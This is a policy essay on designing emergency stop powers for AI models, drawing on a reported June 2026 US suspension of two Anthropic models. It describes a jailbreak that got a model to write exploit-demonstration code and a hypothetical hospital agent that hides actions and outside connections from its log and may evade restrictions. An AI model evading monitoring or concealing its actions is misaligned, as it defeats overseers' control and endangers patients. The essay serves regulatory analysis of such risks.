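If legislators want regulators to settle a disagreement about an AI system quickly, they have to decide in advance who may invoke the rule, against whom and on what evidence. They also have to decide what happens to the system in the meantime, how long an order lasts, who confirms or lifts it, and what the public learns. American officials improvised all of this in June 2026, when they suspended two Anthropic models.

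Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports.

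### Who may invoke the rule, and against whom

If only the safety body can invoke the rule, one accountable official signs each order, but no one can use the rule against a danger that the safety body overlooks. Letting every affected regulator invoke it would catch more dangers, but developers could then receive orders from a dozen regulators. As a compromise, any regulator could request an order, and the safety body would have to answer in writing within a few hours.

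Ministers could also invoke it. They can act fast and voters can remove them, but companies can lobby them in private. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the June order followed concerns Amazon's chief executive raised with the White House. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so the warning may have been proper. A rule that sent such evidence to the safety body first would leave a record of who warned whom.

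Whoever signs the order will often depend on an institute such as AISI for the evidence. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie proposes strict limits on what AISI shares with a regulator, so that developers stay candid. Without an exception, those limits would stop AISI from passing on the findings that matter most. The law could list in advance the few dangers that AISI must report, so that developers know what stays confidential.

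An order to the developer works fastest for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, because a single order covers every user. It can also be too broad. An order about foreigners also cut off Anthropic's American customers. An order to deployers can be narrower. For example, it could stop hospitals from letting an agent change prescriptions but still allow the agent to plan beds. But deployers may not know which model they are using. After the June order, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies check model names, aliases and fallback settings in case their software still called a suspended model.

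The restraint veto is an order to another regulator, and it leaves the model running. It is useful only when that regulator is about to do something dangerous.

### What evidence is enough

The June dispute was mostly about how serious the bypass was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried, including weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass has to be.

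A law could let the safety body act on its own judgement that a model may cause severe harm. This power would cover dangers nobody foresaw, but it would make it easy to justify an order against a politically unpopular company.

Alternatively, the law could list the grounds for an order. In a policy framework published two days before the suspension, Anthropic (2026) suggested letting an agency issue orders only for specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant catastrophic risk. This restrains officials by preventing them from acting on their own assessment of the danger, but it also leaves them unable to act when they see a danger before any evaluator does.

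Small choices of wording matter too. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A safety body that discovered the behaviour in such a test would have no incident to cite. Definitions can also take years to settle. A 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology.

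Regulators could also score the danger. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a scale for *jailbreaks*, techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale would have given both sides in June a common measure of the danger. But developers are writing this one, and its score for the same dangerous ability would fall as ordinary models improve, because the ability would add less to what attackers already have, even though an attack would do just as much damage.

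A regulator should need stronger evidence to stop the model for longer. Reasonable grounds for suspicion could justify a three-day stop, while a month-long stop should require a finding that the danger is more likely real than not.

### What happens when nobody decides in time

The default needs the most care because it determines the outcome whenever officials are overworked, deadlocked or afraid to decide. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal to Congress that Khan examined, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. Under the proposal's default, if CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

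OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than one gatekeeper. Developers would also have to publish CAISI's findings and how they responded. Khan accepts that keeping a government censor from standing between a company and its product is a legitimate aim. She objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and that liability does not undo a catastrophe.

Suppose CAISI can finish 10 reviews a quarter but developers submit 15 models. Under OpenAI's default, five models a quarter would go on the market without a finished review. If every model had to wait for its review, none would be released unreviewed, but 20 would be waiting by the end of the year. The time-limited extension Khan suggests would help with a temporary rush, but not if developers keep submitting more models than CAISI can review.

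Automatic permission also rewards a developer for delivering documents late, unless each day of delay extends the deadline by a day. Automatic refusal lets a regulator block a model by doing nothing, without giving reasons that anyone could challenge.

The right default depends on whether the developer can still withdraw the model and whether people already rely on it.

| Situation | Default if nobody decides in time | Protection against misuse |
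|---|---|---|
| Developer wants to publish weights | No publication | A court can order the regulator to decide by a set date |
| Developer wants to release a hosted model | One extension, then release to a limited group of customers | Late documents extend the deadline |
| Hosted model is already in use | Restrictions stay, but essential functions continue under human supervision | The regulator must publish each extension |

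A limited release is realistic. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

### How an order ends and what the public learns

An order with no end date protects the public until someone repairs the model, but gives officials little reason to hurry. An order that expires after a fixed period forces a decision, though the period may be too short for a repair. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence and improving Fable 5's safeguards. A 72-hour order would have expired before the new safeguards were ready, and someone would have had to decide what to do next.

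In June the Commerce Department both imposed the restrictions and lifted them. Having one department make both decisions was quick, and the department knew the case, but a body that can end its own order can bargain for unrelated concessions. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers more early access and to dedicate staff to the government's priorities. These promises may have been good policy, but Axios reported that it was still unclear what changes had satisfied the department. To prevent such doubts, an order should state what result will end it, such as blocking a specified technique in 99 of 100 attempts.

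A court or another arbiter could confirm the order instead. One option in Anthropic's framework is to let an agency impose emergency measures immediately, which would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set period. But a dangerous model could then return to use because an overloaded court missed the deadline. The law should treat an order that a judge has rejected differently from one that a judge has not yet considered.

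The order and its legal grounds should be published on the first day, and the technical evidence on a fixed later date. Publishing everything at once would help the public judge the order, but it could also help attackers exploit the model. Keeping everything secret would protect the technical details but could also hide a weak case. Khan recommends that developers file complete versions of their redacted reports with a regulator, and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions. Both requirements should also apply to the safety body's evidence.

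Informal requests should go on the record too. If only formal orders had to be published, officials could avoid disclosure by asking a developer to hold a model back, as they did with GPT-5.6. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the parliamentary committee that called for stop powers in Britain also said that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and what right exists to challenge them.

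### A draft clause

With these choices made, a clause for hosted models could read as follows.

1. The head of the safety body may order a developer or deployer to restrict or stop a model for 72 hours, on reasonable grounds to suspect a danger on a published list. The list includes evading monitoring.
2. The order must state what result will end it. The safety body must send it to every affected sector regulator at the same time.
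3. Within four hours, a sector regulator may list functions whose sudden loss would endanger life. The safety body must withdraw those functions in stages over the 72 hours, unless it finds that no restriction can contain the model.
4. The arbiter must confirm, change or lift the order before the 72 hours end.
5. If the arbiter misses that deadline, the order continues for another 72 hours. After that, the listed functions may return, with a person approving every action, until the arbiter decides.
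6. The safety body must publish the order and any extension within a day. It may withhold technical details for up to 90 days.

### An agent that evades monitoring

An AI agent checks drug orders and plans bed use in 40 hospitals. It keeps a log of its actions for staff to review. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the safety body confirms that the agent has been leaving some actions out of the log, including connections to computers outside the hospitals, but nobody knows why.

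The health regulator replies at 1 p.m. that switching the agent off within a day would endanger patients. The hospitals need three days to bring in enough pharmacists to check orders by hand, and the regulator expects a sudden shutdown to seriously harm about 12 patients during those three days. The safety body estimates that each day of unrestricted running carries a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 chance of a major breach, such as corrupted drug records across all 40 hospitals. The developer needs 30 days to repair the agent.

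**If the safety body wins,** it orders a shutdown at 9 a.m. and the agent is off by 11. The health regulator's warning arrives two hours too late. About 12 patients suffer serious harm, while the chance of a breach in the two hours before the agent is off is at most 0.1%. Investigators still have to find out what the agent did through its hidden connections before the shutdown.

**If the health regulator prevails,** it blocks the shutdown at 1 p.m. and the agent runs until its repair 30 days later. No patient suffers from a shutdown. The chance of a major breach over the month is between 3% and 26%, although on Tuesday this looks like the better decision.

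**If either regulator may stop the agent,** the first day goes as it does when the safety body prevails, because the health regulator's objection cannot keep the agent running. But if the repair passes the safety body's tests on day 30 and the health regulator then wants two weeks of trials, the hospitals work by hand until day 44.

Under the draft clause, the safety body issues a 72-hour order at 9 a.m. on Monday. By 11 a.m. hospital network staff have cut the agent's outside connections and removed its permission to change records, and a pharmacist must approve each drug order. At 1 p.m. the health regulator lists drug checks and intensive-care beds as functions that patients cannot safely lose overnight. The agent's other functions are off by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By Wednesday morning, 25 hospitals have enough pharmacists to switch off the listed functions as well, and that evening both regulators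 send their evidence to the arbiter. The other 15 hospitals switch them off by 9 a.m. on Thursday, when the arbiter rules that the agent must stay off until its repair passes the safety body's tests.

With this slower withdrawal, about three patients suffer serious harm. If the restrictions cut the daily chance of a breach by 90%, the chance of a breach over the three days is between 0.04% and 0.4%.

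| Rule | Who decides | Agent off | Patients seriously harmed by the shutdown | Chance of a major breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety body prevails | Safety body, Monday 9 a.m. | Monday 11 a.m. | 12 | 0.01–0.1% |
| Health regulator prevails | Health regulator, Monday 1 p.m. | Not before the repair | 0 | 3–26% |
| Either may stop | Safety body, Monday 9 a.m. | Monday 11 a.m. | 12, or more if the return is late | 0.01–0.1% |
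| Draft clause | Safety body, then arbiter on Thursday | In stages by Thursday 9 a.m. | 3 | 0.04–0.4% |

Compared with an immediate shutdown, the draft clause spares nine patients and adds between 0.03 and 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a breach. It is the better rule unless a breach would seriously harm more than about 3,000 people on the higher estimate of that increase, or about 31,000 on the lower one. Letting the health regulator keep the agent running is better than an immediate shutdown only if a breach would harm fewer than about 50 to 400 people.

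The comparison depends on whether the restrictions work, and an agent that hides its actions may also get around them. If they fail completely, then on the higher estimate the draft clause is worse than an immediate shutdown when a breach would harm more than about 300 people. The hospitals should therefore enforce the restrictions outside the agent, by revoking its passwords and blocking its network connections, rather than rely on instructions to the agent. If the safety body sees even one unexplained connection after 11 a.m. on Monday, it should use the exception in the clause and shut the agent down at once.

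### When a restraint veto is the right tool

A competition authority finds that a dominant developer has unfairly refused to supply its rivals. It plans to order the developer to give 12 rivals the weights of its best model within 30 days. In the same month, a transparency regulator plans to make the developer publish its complete security test results, which describe 40 unrepaired flaws.

The danger comes from the two planned orders, not from anything the safety body wants the developer to stop doing, so this is a case for a restraint veto. If each of the 12 rivals has a 2% chance of having its copy of the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 22%. Publishing the flaws would be as irreversible as a theft of the weights, because attackers could use each flaw until someone repaired it.

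The safety body should forbid only the dangerous way of carrying out each order. The competition authority could make the developer sell rivals access to the model on the developer's servers at a regulated price. The transparency regulator could publish a summary now and each flaw once it is repaired or a deadline passes, so that the developer couldn't keep flaws secret by leaving them unrepaired. If the safety body is wrong, rivals and researchers lose some months, and the other regulators can issue their original orders later.

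A dominant company would welcome this veto because it protects the company's most valuable asset from competitors, so the company would have a strong reason to exaggerate the danger of sharing. The veto should therefore expire after a few months unless the arbiter renews it, and should never block a fine.

The June suspension was possible only because Anthropic ran Fable 5 on its own servers. The company could turn the model off, add a safeguard and bring it back for everyone. If it had published the weights on 9 June, every existing copy would have kept working despite the order three days later. Khan adds that a developer cannot observe incidents once the weights are published, so a regulator that relied on the developer's reports would learn little about later incidents.

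But a service that can be recalled is less reliable. Just Security reports that some allied governments were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the American order cut them off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". A hospital with its own copy of a model would not face that risk. Regulators who insist on hosted models for safety should therefore require deployers to keep a tested replacement, which could be an older model.

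### Judging the rule in operation

A parliamentary committee reviewing the clause after two years should first measure how long decisions took. It needs separate figures for the time from first evidence to the order, from the order to the restriction taking effect, and from then to the arbiter's ruling. The safety body should also report its slowest case, because an average can hide a long delay in the case that mattered.

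Reversals are harder to interpret. If the arbiter overturns most orders, the safety body is probably acting on weak evidence. If it overturns none, the orders may all be sound, or the arbiter may be approving whatever it receives. A few cases can't settle the question, because even if one order in five is wrong, there is about a 33% chance that five orders in a row are all correct. Reviewers should also read the cases in which the safety body considered an order and decided against it, because a count of reversals leaves out dangers the safety body missed.

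The committee should compare the number of formal orders with the number of threats and informal requests. If officials issue two orders and make 30 requests in a year, developers are probably changing their plans in response to pressure that no arbiter has examined. Some of those requests will have saved everyone time, so the committee should check what evidence officials gave and whether the developer felt free to refuse.

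Regulators can test the rule in joint exercises before an emergency. Once a year, they could rehearse the agent case with a developer and several hospitals, and one ward could switch its software off for a few hours with extra staff present. The organisers would time how long the hospitals took to find every product that used the model. They could also include both a false alarm and a real danger in the scenario, to see whether officials can tell them apart under pressure. If nobody in the exercise can name the arbiter's deputy at 2 a.m., the 72-hour limit will probably be missed in a real case.

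Signs of obstruction can include a developer handing over test logs in the last hour before a deadline, or a sector regulator claiming in every case that patients will suffer but not listing the functions concerned. Signs of excess caution include orders that always stop a whole model when a restriction would be enough, and orders that stay in force after the developer has met the stated condition.

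Political pressure is easiest to detect by comparing how officials treat similar models. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. In June, Anthropic claimed that rival models could do what had alarmed the government, and Just Security described suspicions that senior officials were picking favourites. Officials could have addressed both the claim and the suspicions by running the same test on the rival models and publishing the results. The safety body should have to do this within a week of every order, and explain any decision to restrict one developer's model but not an equally dangerous one.
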